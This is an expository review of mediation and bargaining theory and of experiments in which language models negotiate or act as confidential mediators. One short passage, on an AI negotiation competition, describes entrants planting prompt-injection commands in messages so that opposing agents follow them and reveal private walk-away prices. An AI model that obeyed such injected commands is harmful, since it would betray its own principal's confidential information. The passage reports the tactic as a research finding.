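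Fey and Ramsay prove that, in a wide class of crises, the parties can reach exactly the same equilibrium outcomes by talking directly as they can through a mediator who has no independent information, cannot verify what they report, and cannot change their options or payoffs. It makes no difference whether the mediator is neutral or biased, or whether the messages are private. The proof also assumes that either side can reject a settlement and that the uncertainty concerns each side's own costs or preferences.

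The theorem does not cover mediators who bring their own facts. Fey and Ramsay give the example of Robert Gates, an American official who went to India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis with US intelligence and the results of war games, which suggested that war would benefit neither side. When Fey and Ramsay reanalysed data on international disputes, they found that mediators who only passed on information, with no source of their own, had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. This fits the theorem, but it may also reflect which disputes diplomats choose to mediate.

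An AI that has only interviewed the two sides is like a mediator without independent information. One that can check market prices or delivery schedules is closer to Gates. The theorem also applies to direct conflicts of interest, and Fey and Ramsay note that mediation can help in other games, where the players have something to coordinate. The machine sale involves both, since the parties have opposing interests on price but want the same location.

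The parties may also not know how much a settlement is worth to them. Gottardi and Mezzetti's *Shuttle Diplomacy* (2024) models a mediator who meets them separately, helps each gradually discover that value, and proposes terms along the way. In the model, this can always produce an efficient settlement, whereas single-step mediation cannot. The result is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's, which assumes that the parties know their valuations from the start. It suggests that a mediator can do more for people who are still working out what they want. A conversational AI might also have an advantage over a form in helping such people.

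### Why more issues make honesty easier

A mediator can limit how often negotiators exaggerate when they have many decisions to make. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) gives an example in which the seller values an object at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 and the buyer values it at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, all equally likely. With one object, no voluntary and unsubsidised procedure is efficient. Now suppose there are 500 such objects, and the mediator requires each side to report each of its five possible values exactly 100 times. An object is then sold, at the average of the two reports, if the buyer reports the higher value.

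The seller can no longer claim to value every object highly. If she overstates her value for one object, she must understate it for another, and she would rather keep the objects she really values. She does best by reporting as truthfully as the quota allows. The quota will still force a few false reports, since she might happen to value 108 of the objects at 0.9. But the proportion of false reports shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of objects, so quadrupling the number of objects halves it. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected a bound in the original paper, and the main theorem survived. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined version for bargaining in which the loss shrinks exponentially.

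The result requires many similar, independent decisions and a mediator who knows how often each valuation should occur. A machine sale has only four issues, and nobody knows how often sellers of machines care most about payment terms. Each party must also accept or reject the whole set of decisions, because being able to drop individual ones would give them a reason to lie again. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee honesty in an ordinary negotiation, but its principle is still useful. A mediator who asks people to divide 100 points among the issues will learn more than one who lets them call every issue vital.

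Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025), in *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals*, found another route, which works with only a few issues when both sides know how much they could gain in total but not which items they should trade. Bochet and colleagues give an example with three items. In dollars, each is worth $50 to the buyer, and they cost the seller $40, $90 and $40. Trading the first and third yields a total gain of $20. The buyer knows this total but not the separate costs. He offers $30 for any one item, $80 for any two and $130 for all three, so he would gain $20 whichever offer the seller took. Only the offer of $80 for the first and third items covers her costs, so her choice shows which items to trade.

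In this version, the buyer keeps the whole gain because the seller cannot make a counteroffer. If the seller can make one, they share the gain and the outcome is still efficient. When the parties can only make separate offers for each item, every equilibrium loses some of the gains.

Bochet and colleagues tested this with 510 participants, who bargained over three items by exchanging price offers through computers. Each item was worth between 0 and 33 to each side. The table shows how often pairs traded the items they should have. A small gain is 8 or less.

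| What the pairs knew | Items with a small gain | All items with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own values | 57% | 76% |
| Also the total gain, with separate offers only | 54% | 72% |
| Also the total gain, with bundles allowed | 72% | 79% |
| Everything | 81% | 82% |

Knowing the total helped only when the pairs could bundle items, as the theory predicts. Pairs who knew only their own values traded more than half of the small-gain items, although fully strategic parties with the same information would trade none, even under the best possible procedure. More information also reduced agreement on items with a gain of more than 15, from 91 per cent among pairs who knew only their own values to 79 per cent among those who knew everything. The researchers attribute this to brinkmanship and disagreements about fair shares. A go-between who announces how much is at stake could therefore help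 the parties find small gains but make them less likely to agree on large ones.

### What changes when the go-between is an AI

Yang and Nyarko propose that an AI act as an "information fiduciary", a third party that learns both sides' secrets under legal or technical constraints against using them to harm whoever disclosed them. Protecting those secrets requires more than not repeating them, because a proposal can also give them away. If the AI suggests that the seller of the machine get her payment terms and the buyer his delivery date, he can guess what she told it. He can then reject the proposal and use that information in further bargaining. Confidentiality protects her better when he has little left to bargain for, which is one argument for waiting to involve the AI until the parties have struck a deal.

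Lowering the cost of interviews and calculations may matter as much as secrecy. In Chang and colleagues' model, the two sides cooperate best when they are evenly matched on a combination of bargaining power and the cost of gathering information. If that cost falls for both, a weaker party may find it worth looking for gains it previously ignored. But if it falls for only one, the other can end up worse off, because the two find it harder to agree on how much to investigate.

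An AI might also be easier to bind to a rule than a human mediator. The best procedure in the one-item case requires the coordinator to declare no deal when v is 0.6 and c is 0.4, even though it knows that both sides would gain from one. If the parties expected it to relent, they would distort their reports. A human mediator would find it hard to keep silent about such a deal, and a chatbot trained to be helpful might too, but a short program that applies a published formula would follow the rule.

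Yang and Nyarko cite conflicting studies on whether people confide more in machines than in other people. Lucas et al. (2014) found that people were more willing to disclose personal information when they believed their interviewer was a computer, while Merwin et al. (2025) found that people disclosed about as much to an AI as to a human. Even if the earlier finding is right, it may not apply to negotiation. A patient who hides how much he drinks is probably afraid of being judged, and a machine may ease that fear. But the seller who hides her priorities is afraid of getting a worse price, which gives her the same reason to be cautious with software as with a person.

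A negotiator may also lie to the AI. Suppose an AI asks both sides of the machine sale how many points each issue is worth to them, then proposes the best deal that gives them equal scores. If both are honest, each gets 68 points. Now suppose the seller wants the same location as the buyer but tells the AI she wants the other one. If the AI gives the buyer his preferred location and compensates her with a better price, her true score is 74 and his is 62.

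The lie is risky, though. If the AI gives her the location she claimed to want and compensates the buyer instead, she gets only 50. If both of them tell the same lie, the AI concludes that they agree on the location neither wants, and each ends up with 56. The AI would report 68 for each, so its figures would not show the loss. It could ask why each side prefers a location and look for inconsistencies, but a careful liar would have prepared a reason.

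People may hide their true limits even when they have no incentive to lie. In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, Parco and Murphy (2012) studied sealed offers with a bonus for reaching a settlement. In some cases the bonus was large enough to make honesty the best strategy whatever the other side did, but people still made offers less generous than their true limits. An AI mediator may therefore have to make honesty in people's interest and also persuade them that it is.

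### Can one intermediary be loyal to both sides?

The idea of an information fiduciary comes from a debate about online platforms, which Yang and Nyarko summarise. The law professor Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies that collect people's personal data should owe them duties of care and loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that a company cannot be loyal both to its users and to shareholders who profit from exploiting them. They also feared that the label would mainly delay more fundamental regulation. Andrew Tuch answered in 2021 that fiduciary law often governs people who owe duties to several parties, and that the objection about loyalty confuses a firm's duties with those of its managers.

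Yang and Nyarko think the objection applies less to their own system, which serves two people in one transaction and makes no money from their information. That is true of an experiment, but a commercial service would have to earn money somehow. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated how a broker who controlled all trade between the two parties would maximise profit. In the uniform case, the broker would arrange a sale only if v exceeded c by at least 1/2. The traders would keep a quarter of the possible gains, compared with 27/32 when they exchange sealed offers directly. Competition or a flat fee would weaken this incentive, but a promise of confidentiality would not.

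Besides the conflict between users and shareholders, the two clients' interests conflict with each other. An AI that knows both sides' points in the machine sale can propose 68 each, or 84 for the buyer and 52 for the seller. Both deals improve on an even split, but an adviser loyal only to the buyer would have to prefer the second, while one loyal only to the seller would have to reject it. A shared intermediary therefore cannot owe each client the best available deal, but it can owe them narrower duties, such as keeping their confidences, proposing nothing it expects to leave either of them worse off, and telling them in advance how it will divide any gain. Telling them in advance matters because the seller cannot judge the risk of revealing her 40 points until she knows how the AI will use that information.

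## Can language models find good trades at all?

A go-between that keeps secrets and divides gains by an announced rule is useful only if it can find gains to divide. To find them, it may need to compute a good package from known priorities, infer priorities from what people say, and propose terms that nobody has listed.

Ordinary optimization software can compute the package without a language model. If points on separate issues add up, a program can give each side's points a weight, pick the outcome with the highest weighted total on each issue, and reach a deal on the Pareto frontier. Changing the weights can produce a different deal on the frontier. For nine issues with five outcomes each, the program scores 45 outcomes instead of comparing almost two million deals. The search is harder when issues interact, for example when a buyer will accept late delivery only with a discount, but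 conventional software can handle many of these cases.

Language models can help more with inferring priorities. A buyer may write that his production line can't stand idle in March and never mention points. An optimizer can't use that sentence, but a language model can treat it as evidence that delivery matters to him. It might also propose a term that neither side has listed, like Follett's second window. For example, the seller of a machine could lend the buyer an older one until his arrives.

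The experiments below test the computing and, less directly, the inferring. They hardly test inventing terms, because researchers score deals from a fixed list of outcomes, so a model that proposed lending a machine would earn no points for it.

### Language models against trained students

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave students and language models scenarios from an MBA negotiation course. One scenario was a job offer with several issues. 23 pairs of students negotiated it at the end of the course, and each of 13 models negotiated it with a copy of itself.

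The researchers measured created value as the "total pie", the points both sides gained beyond their walk-away values, scaled so that 1 was the maximum. This is a stricter test than a share of all the points. If each side of the machine sale had an alternative worth 40 points, an even split would get 74 per cent of the maximum joint points but create only 20 of the 56 points available beyond those alternatives, or 36 per cent.

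Some models also negotiated with scaffolding, extra software steps that prompted them to track what each side seemed to want and to plan each round. The table shows the average pie for the students and some of the models.

| Negotiators | Without scaffolding | With scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.874 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
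| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

Without scaffolding, OpenAI's GPT-5 created significantly more value than the students, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash created significantly less. With scaffolding, no model did significantly worse than the students. The models that were already ahead gained little, which suggests that the others could find the trades but did not look for them systematically. The scaffolding combined two kinds of help, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. In scenarios with several issues, it also lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of correct calculations from 80 to 57 per cent.

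The models as a group probably look better than they should, because Zhu and colleagues had screened out any that could not complete this same job-offer scenario. That screening would not explain GPT-5's lead over the students.

Right after coaching on this type of problem, students also negotiated directly with a scaffolded GPT-5 over a different job offer, this one with seven issues. In a balanced sample of 40 completed deals, they took 54 per cent of the pie on average, but the difference from an even share could have been due to chance. When students sold a property to GPT-5 with only the price to settle, GPT-5 took 60 per cent. These percentages don't measure how much of the available value the pair found.

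Models have improved quickly, so results from 2024 that show weak bargaining are a poor guide to current systems. In PieArena, GPT-4.1 got 5 per cent of its calculations right and GPT-5.2 got all of them right. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models haggled over a price with a simulated counterpart. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, captured 19 per cent of the available surplus. A fixed rule that gave up 30 per cent of the remaining distance to its limit at each offer captured 39 per cent, and the twelve newer models captured between 52 and 69 per cent.

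### Knowing the priorities and using them

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Two copies of a model each held a stock of two resources and could exchange up to eight messages about swapping units. Each copy knew what a unit of each resource was worth to it. The researchers varied what each copy knew about the other: nothing, which resource the other valued more, or the other's exact values.

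Pairs of GPT-6 Sol agents realised 98 per cent of the possible gains when they knew only each other's rankings, and 91 per cent when they knew the exact values. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 72 to 86 per cent when given the exact values.

To explain this, Erdogan and colleagues compared the best trade that either agent proposed with the trade they completed. In this simple market, the strongest models could already find good trades from the rankings. From exact values, they could also work out how much more to demand, so the disclosure dilemma arises even between agents that have no trouble with the arithmetic. In markets where the second agent had more room to exploit the first, GPT-6 Sol made 1.50 counteroffers per negotiation that raised its own gain but lowered the total, up from 0.63 with rankings alone. As a share of the maximum total, the second agent's gain rose by 11 percentage points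 and the first agent's fell by about 23.

Exact values were more useful in harder searches. With ten resources, they improved the best proposal for all ten models and the completed trade for nine. GPT-5.1 went from 64 to 80 per cent of the possible gains. The researchers also tried a mediator whose goal was to maximise the total, subject to both agents' consent. With exact values, the mediator came close to the best possible result. In the same markets, agents bargaining directly did better with rankings alone than with exact values. This supports giving the details to a neutral party rather than to the opponent. But the markets made the direction of trade easy to guess, since each agent preferred the resource that the other had plenty of.

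Models can also fail to use information about the other side's priorities. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two open models from 2025, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, negotiate a car purchase with ten terms. Agents that received a ranked list of the other side's priorities described them accurately in their written reasoning, but often conceded on them without getting anything important in return. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's result improved and the seller's got worse. Requiring each agent to name a concession and a demand before every offer made individual offers look more strategic, but did not make the final deals more efficient.

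The choice of score affects how good the models look. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that agents bargaining over the quantity and payment in a supply contract captured 95 per cent of the best possible surplus, before subtracting losses from delay. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and the delay reduced that surplus by between 21 and 34 per cent. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a Claude model came within a narrow band of the frontier in only 21 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.4 in 15 per cent. The scenarios differ, but both kinds of result could occur even in a single scenario, because a pair can regularly get most of the value and seldom reach the frontier.

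### Inferring priorities from conversation

One test of how well models infer priorities uses CaSiNo, a collection of conversations in which two people divide packages of food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person privately ranks the three items, so a random guess at someone's ranking is right one time in six.

Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, compared systems that read part of a conversation and predict one person's order of priorities. A general model with 70 billion parameters scored 37 out of 100 for predicting the exact order, and a much smaller model they trained for the task scored 54. Both did better than guessing, but a mediator preparing a proposal would still have to check the predictions with the negotiators.

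Cui and Lin also trained a small model to state how likely it considered each order before it acted. In the 181 decisions they examined, the model's favoured order was correct 116 times, but in 67 of those cases it did not choose the best move according to a simple calculation from its stated beliefs. Passing these beliefs to an ordinary optimizer would avoid this error, but the system would still act on wrong beliefs in the other 65 decisions.

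Larger and newer models have related problems. Zhang and colleagues asked models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to estimate a simulated counterpart's price limit, urgency and bargaining stance. Over ten rounds, no frontier model's estimates became more accurate overall. All 13 models captured less surplus when the counterpart's wording gave useful clues to its stance, because friendly words led them to concede too much. These negotiations were only about price, so there were no trades across issues to find, but finding such trades through conversation also requires turning a counterpart's remarks into better offers.

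Longer conversations can help. When the agents in Erdogan and colleagues' trading experiment knew nothing about each other's values at the start, extending the talks from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's realised gains by 31 percentage points. When they had exact values from the start, the extra messages added only 3 points. The agents apparently used the conversation to learn much of what they hadn't been told about each other's values.

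### Warm agents and dominant agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with every other agent in three scenarios: a chair sale, a lease and a job offer. The lease and the job offer involved several issues and had room for trades. MIT Sloan puts the total at more than 180,000 negotiations.

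The researchers had another model rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. In the lease and job negotiations, warm agents earned more points and created more value with their counterparts. Most of this advantage came from reaching deals more often, so it is weak evidence that warmth helped them discover trades. Among completed deals, warmth was not significantly associated with value creation, and warm agents earned fewer points. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they completed.

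The warmth result is therefore stronger evidence about avoiding breakdowns than about finding hidden value. It is also only a correlation, since the entrants chose their own instructions, and those who asked for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways.

Some entrants used prompt injection, which means putting commands into messages to the other agent so that it follows them instead of its owner's instructions. This can make an agent reveal private information, such as its walk-away price. A person bargaining through an agent could thus lose the protection of secrecy without deciding to disclose anything.

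Other studies focus on how models claim value. In 2025, *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four language models, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. People adapted smoothly to the situation, while the models tended to anchor at the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible, whatever their leverage. An agent that anchors this way will probably learn little from the other side's reactions.

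In December 2026, Yale University announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The analysis examines which model comes out ahead and why, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), but the announcement named neither the models nor the winner. The winner is not necessarily the model that finds the most value for both sides.

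### People who bargain with an AI

In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 32 people negotiate a lease with GPT-4, which played the landlord. They bargained over one, three, five and seven issues, in varying order. Each issue had seven options, and the middle one was often not the best for the two sides together. On utilities, for example, the middle option gave them a combined 120 points, and the best gave 135.

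The participants' payoffs, as a percentage of the maximum, held steady up to three issues, then fell sharply at five and again at seven. This is close to the three-issue turning point that Warsitzka and colleagues found in negotiations between people. But the lower payoffs don't prove that the pairs missed more joint value, because GPT-4 may have claimed a larger share.

The participants then repeated the task with a display that estimated, from the landlord's offers, which options the landlord might accept, and highlighted those that were also good for the tenant. With the display, their payoffs no longer fell significantly as issues were added. Everyone used the display second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. All the issues carried equal weight, which left less room for trades across issues than in the machine sale, so the experiment is better evidence that people lose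 track of many options than that they overlook such trades.

### When the person's own priorities are uncertain

In nearly all these experiments, researchers assign the payoffs, so each agent knows exactly what its side wants. Zhu and colleagues note that real users' preferences on one issue may depend on another, and that some trades, such as safety for money, may be taboo.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), AI agents had to learn what people wanted before trading for them. Employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, each brought in a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Claude agents then traded the books for them. The employees also ranked ten books themselves, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that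 the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented.

The agents could not detect a similar mistake in the machine sale. Suppose the seller has never worked out her points, and after a short interview her agent records delivery as worth 40 to her and payment as worth 16, the reverse of the true values. Her priorities now look identical to the buyer's, so the agents find nothing to trade. They might split the three opposed issues evenly and choose the shared location, for 56 points each. By their figures, the total of 112 is the maximum, but with her real priorities the maximum is 136.

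She could also end up worse off than with an even split. Her agent might concede both payment and price to win the delivery date. It would score this deal at 52 points, slightly more than the 50 she would get by splitting every issue, but the deal is worth only 28 to her. More bargaining between the agents would not expose the error. She might notice it if her agent showed her both packages and asked which she preferred before it agreed to either.

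## Can a third party improve a deal after it has been struck?

A third party can help negotiators without bargaining for them or even being present while they bargain. In 1985 Howard Raiffa, a professor at Harvard Business School, proposed that negotiators first reach a deal on their own and then let someone else try to improve it. He called the improved deal a post-settlement settlement.

### Raiffa's procedure

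As Yang and Nyarko describe it, the procedure has four steps:

1. The parties negotiate in the usual way and reach an agreement.
2. A neutral third party talks to each side separately and in confidence about what it wants.
3. The third party looks for a deal that both sides should prefer, and proposes it.
4. Each side accepts or rejects the proposal. Unless both accept, the first agreement stands.

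Suppose the parties in the machine sale split every issue evenly and get 50 points each. The third party then learns their priorities and proposes the trade that gives them 68 each. If either refuses, both keep their 50. The first deal is now each side's walk-away value, so a party who judges the proposal correctly cannot lose by considering it.

Waiting for a first deal is risky, though. A seller whose alternative is worth 60 points will refuse the even split, and the talks may end before anyone proposes the trade.

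Negotiators can also try this without a third party. In *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, Weiss describes the parties pausing before they carry out their agreement to ask each other whether they could improve it. Harvard's Program on Negotiation also recommends the idea to people whose deal already satisfies both sides. Few people seem to know about it. *Postsettlement settlements*, a chapter in a book on decision-making, reports that its author had not met a single business person who did.

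### Does a settled price make people more open?

Yang and Nyarko explain the case for waiting with the example of a buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch. She hides her deadline while they negotiate the price, because the seller could use it to hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, that risk is gone and she can safely ask for a quick transfer. The seller can then admit that he wants a quick sale too, which he had hidden to avoid seeming eager.

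The most direct evidence they cite is a procurement auction that Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang studied in 2020. The suppliers knew which project location the buyer valued most, and it was also the cheapest for them to supply. If they recommended it before the auction, competition could lower the price and pass their savings to the buyer. If the winner recommended it afterwards, the winner kept the savings. Only 42 per cent of bidders recommended it beforehand, while 94 per cent of winners did afterwards.

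The location in that auction was a compatible issue, and by the end the winner had nothing to lose by mentioning it. Trades across issues are harder because the two sides still have to divide the gain. In the machine sale, each side keeps at least the 50 points it already has from the even split, but the other 36 are still open. The third party could propose 68 each, or nearly 85 for the buyer and 50 for the seller, so each side still has a reason to slant its answers.

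Yang and Nyarko acknowledge this objection, writing that a pessimist could see the second round as just another negotiation with better fallbacks. They cite two studies suggesting that a better fallback may not make negotiators more open and may even make them less so. They also cite Fey and Ramsay's theorem, under which a go-between who only passes on what the parties say cannot improve on direct talks.

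The argument is also weaker when the first agreement leaves important terms open. If the parties have agreed on a price for the domain but not on a transfer date, the seller can still ask for something in return for a fast transfer, so the buyer's deadline is as useful to the seller as it was before the agreement.

Negotiators who know that a second round is coming may also behave differently in the first. Suppose a third party will always propose the deal that gives both sides equal gains over their first agreement. If the buyer and seller start from the even split, they end with 68 points each. If the buyer instead holds out for his delivery date and gets it, and they split the rest evenly, he starts from 70 and the seller from 42, and they end with 82 and 54. Holding out in the first round gives the buyer 14 more points in the final deal and the seller 14 fewer.

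Both sides therefore have reason to fight harder over the first deal. They also have less reason to look for trades in it, since someone else will do that later. If the second round works well, the only harm is some extra haggling. But if the harder bargaining makes the first round fail, the parties may lose a deal they would otherwise have found without help. A researcher can avoid the problem by not telling the parties about the second round in advance, but a commercial service could not keep it a surprise for long.

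### Software before language models

Well before language models, researchers used software as the third party. The software needed preferences expressed as numbers, so in a typical system each user divides points among the issues and rates the possible outcomes on each one. The program then values a package by adding up its points. The payoff table for the machine sale uses the same additive value model, but there the experimenter supplies the numbers. When the parties reach a deal, the program looks for other packages that would give at least one side more points and neither side fewer.

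The machine sale shows what such a search produces. If each of the four issues has only three possible outcomes (one extreme, halfway and the other extreme), there are 81 packages. Ten of them are better for both sides than splitting everything down the middle. The program can discard seven of these because the deal worth 68 to each is better still for both. That leaves three:

| Package | Delivery, payment and location | Price | Buyer | Seller |
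|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buyer's date, seller's terms, shared location | Buyer's choice | 84 | 52 |
| B | Same | Halfway | 68 | 68 |
| C | Same | Seller's choice | 52 | 84 |

The program has found the trade and the shared location. But because the three packages differ only in price, the parties may start haggling over price again.

Some systems intervened before the parties had reached a deal. The patent *Computer-based method and apparatus for interactive computer-assisted negotiations* describes one that started from the parties' conflicting proposals. It used linear programming, a standard optimization method, to search for a package that would leave each party at least as satisfied as their own proposal would. If everyone accepted the package, they would negotiate from there.

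In *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations*, Rangaswamy and Shell (1997) tested a more complete system called Negotiation Assistant. It helped people analyse their preferences before the talks, scored each offer against those preferences during the talks, and suggested improvements once the parties had a deal. In a simulated sale, 29 of 68 pairs who used it reached an integrative settlement, compared with 4 of 34 pairs who negotiated face to face or by email.

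The post-settlement stage probably contributed little to that result. Yang and Nyarko report that 14 pairs reached it with an inefficient deal, meaning one not on the Pareto frontier. Six of these pairs reopened the deal, and only three improved it. Most of the benefit seems to have come earlier, from helping people work out their priorities and keep track of offers.

A larger body of evidence comes from Inspire, a web-based system widely used in research. Kersten and Noronha (1997), in *Supporting International Negotiation with a WWW-Based System*, divide its process into preparation, negotiation and post-settlement renegotiation. When a pair settled for an inefficient deal, Inspire offered up to five efficient alternatives. Gettinger, Filzmoser and Koeszegi (2016), in *Why can’t we settle again?*, studied what pairs did next in a scenario about bicycle parts. The table gives the counts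 Yang and Nyarko report for both systems.

| System | Pairs with an inefficient deal | Reopened it | Improved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation Assistant | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Inspire | 163 | 52 | 21 |

About one Inspire pair in eight ended with a better deal, and most of the others never tried for one. Cray and Kersten (1999), in *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises*, found even less interest. In their preliminary results from 605 negotiations, only 20.8 per cent of the negotiators with an inefficient deal entered the post-settlement phase. Pairs who did reopen their deals improved them much more often, in three out of six cases with Negotiation Assistant and 21 out of 52 on Inspire.

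### Why most pairs kept the worse deal

These refusals are puzzling because, according to their own ratings, people should have preferred the suggested packages. The ratings may have been out of date. Both systems used preferences people stated before the talks, but Rangaswamy and Shell's participants said theirs had changed during the negotiation, which made the packages unattractive. Inspire did not let users revise their ratings at the post-settlement stage.

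The software also left users to do the hardest part themselves, which was to go back to the other side and negotiate again to get the gain. Participants told Rangaswamy and Shell that this revived the discomfort of bargaining, as a choice among packages A, B and C would. On Inspire, only about half the pairs who entered the post-settlement phase exchanged two or more messages there. Gettinger and colleagues also found that the chance of improvement varied with a pair's gender mix and with differences in how well the two knew the language.

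Kersten and Noronha (1998), in *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises*, illustrate other reasons with an invented wage negotiation. They checked its reasoning against a union negotiator's experience. A union and a company bargain over salary and the number of widgets workers must make before earning a bonus. The union opens at $7,000 and 1,200 widgets, and management at $3,400 and 5,100. They settle on $4,700 and 3,300.

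An analyst then works out both sides' preferences and finds two packages that each side should prefer to the existing deal. The analyst calculates that one would raise management's score from 25.1 to 26.8. A member of the management team says she can't see any improvement, and notes that the figures average the whole team's views. The team tries to decide whether its trade-off between widgets and salary is really 2.7, and realises it can't give a precise figure. When the analyst asks for a simple ranking instead, management puts one of the new packages clearly above the existing deal. The union also prefers that package, but after a similar discussion the existing deal stands.

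Kersten and Noronha argue that such behaviour can be rational. Reopening the talks might endanger what the parties have already won, and it would take time that executives and union leaders could spend on other work. The same paper cites an experiment in which students refused to move to an efficient deal when the researchers showed them one. The students may have felt they had finished the exercise. Kersten and Mallory (1998), in *Rational Inefficient Compromises in Negotiation*, likewise question the assumption that rational negotiators should accept every Pareto improvement an outside party suggests.

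A score sheet measures only the terms of a deal, so a package worth two extra points may still leave the parties worse off if getting it takes an afternoon and puts the first deal at risk. Some of the "waste" that researchers find in negotiated agreements may therefore be gains that weren't worth the time and risk of pursuing. If a short conversation with an AI can replace the ratings and the second round of haggling, gains that were too small to pursue may become worthwhile.

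### A language model as the third party

Yang and Nyarko know of no earlier published study in which a confidential language model proposed a binding replacement for a deal between two real parties. In their experiment, run in January 2026, 344 adults in the United States, recruited through the online service Prolific, negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. One person in each pair played a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. The scenario was adapted from a Harvard teaching case.

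The participants negotiated by text chat and could send binding offers containing a price and, optionally, other terms. Each earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how good the final agreement was for them. The instructions explained that both partners could earn the bonus without competing for it, but that anyone who failed to reach a deal would get none.

For about half the pairs, the first agreement was final. The others then worked with two AI agents, both running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The first agent interviewed each participant privately for three minutes. It had the agreement and the chat transcript but not the participants' confidential instructions, although participants could paste in anything they wanted to share. It asked about their situation, then raised terms that might interest them. The second agent read both interviews and wrote a revised deal. Each participant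 saw the old and new deals side by side and decided privately whether to accept the new one, which took effect only if both accepted.

GPT-4.1's poor arithmetic in PieArena mattered less here, because its job was to ask questions and draft terms. The design also avoided several faults of the earlier software. The interviews took place after the first deal, so they could capture preferences that had changed during the talks. The participants did not have to assign points or face each other again.

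Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87 per cent. In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one pair neither did. Afterwards all participants rated five statements on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Average without AI | Average with AI |
|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the final agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| The agreement feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
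| I think the other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
| The agreement is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 |

The first four differences were statistically significant, and the last was not. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in satisfaction with the agreement was 0.38 to 1.11 points. The results barely changed when the researchers accounted for each pair having negotiated together.

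The AI kept the original price in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. Instead of changing the price, it usually added terms. Seventy proposals specified when the sale would close or how the buyer would pay. Sixty-five covered the transfer process and its fees, 44 contained additional promises between the parties, 33 covered assurances about the domain or related assets, and 21 provided for written documentation. The participants' own agreements seldom contained anything besides a price, and most of the extra terms they did write only restated the price or who would own the domain.

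The experiment also provides a limited check on whether people hold back when they expect a second round. Before negotiating, the pairs in the AI group read that an AI would later look for "win-win improvements" to their agreement. If they had left extra terms for the AI to find, their first agreements should have contained fewer of them than the other group's. At least one such term appeared in 12 of their 75 first agreements, compared with 8 of 83 in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But both groups wrote so few extra terms that there was little room for a decline. The comparison also doesn't measure whether people fought harder over the price.

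### Does acceptance show that both sides gained?

Yang and Nyarko conclude from the 87 per cent acceptance rate that the AI could "routinely identify Pareto-dominant agreements" (Pareto improvements). The main difficulty is that the researchers did not assign points to terms such as a fast transfer or a payment date, so they could not calculate what any added term was worth to either party, or tell whether a participant had accepted a good proposal or a bad one.

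The bonus makes this harder to interpret. Participants knew that it depended on the whole agreement, "including price and other terms", but not how much each term would count, so a participant might accept a longer agreement because it looked more like what the researchers wanted. Participants had also read in the instructions that the researchers had designed the AI to find improvements for both sides.

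The satisfaction ratings are inconclusive because the groups differed in more than the terms of their deals. Participants in the AI group had a private conversation about what they wanted, while the other group had nothing comparable. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that part of the effect may come from the extra attention, participants' guesses about what the researchers hoped to find, or the description of the proposal as a win-win. They asked for ratings only at the end, so there is no record of how satisfied each person was with the first deal.

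Another problem is that many of the added terms were routine. Almost any sale of a web domain needs a payment date and a transfer procedure, and a lawyer who had met neither party could have suggested both. The law professor Eliza Mik (2026) argues that a contract's commercial viability depends on its substance, and that language models capture the relationships between words well but not how words relate to the world. An agreement can therefore look more professional without being worth more to the people who signed it.

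Even a routine term, such as a payment date, can be valuable because it may prevent a quarrel. If preventing quarrels were the main benefit, though, one might expect people with the fuller agreements to find them clearer, and they did not. Clarity ratings were already above 6 out of 7 without the AI, so there was little room for improvement. People who have just agreed on a price may also not notice what their agreement leaves out.

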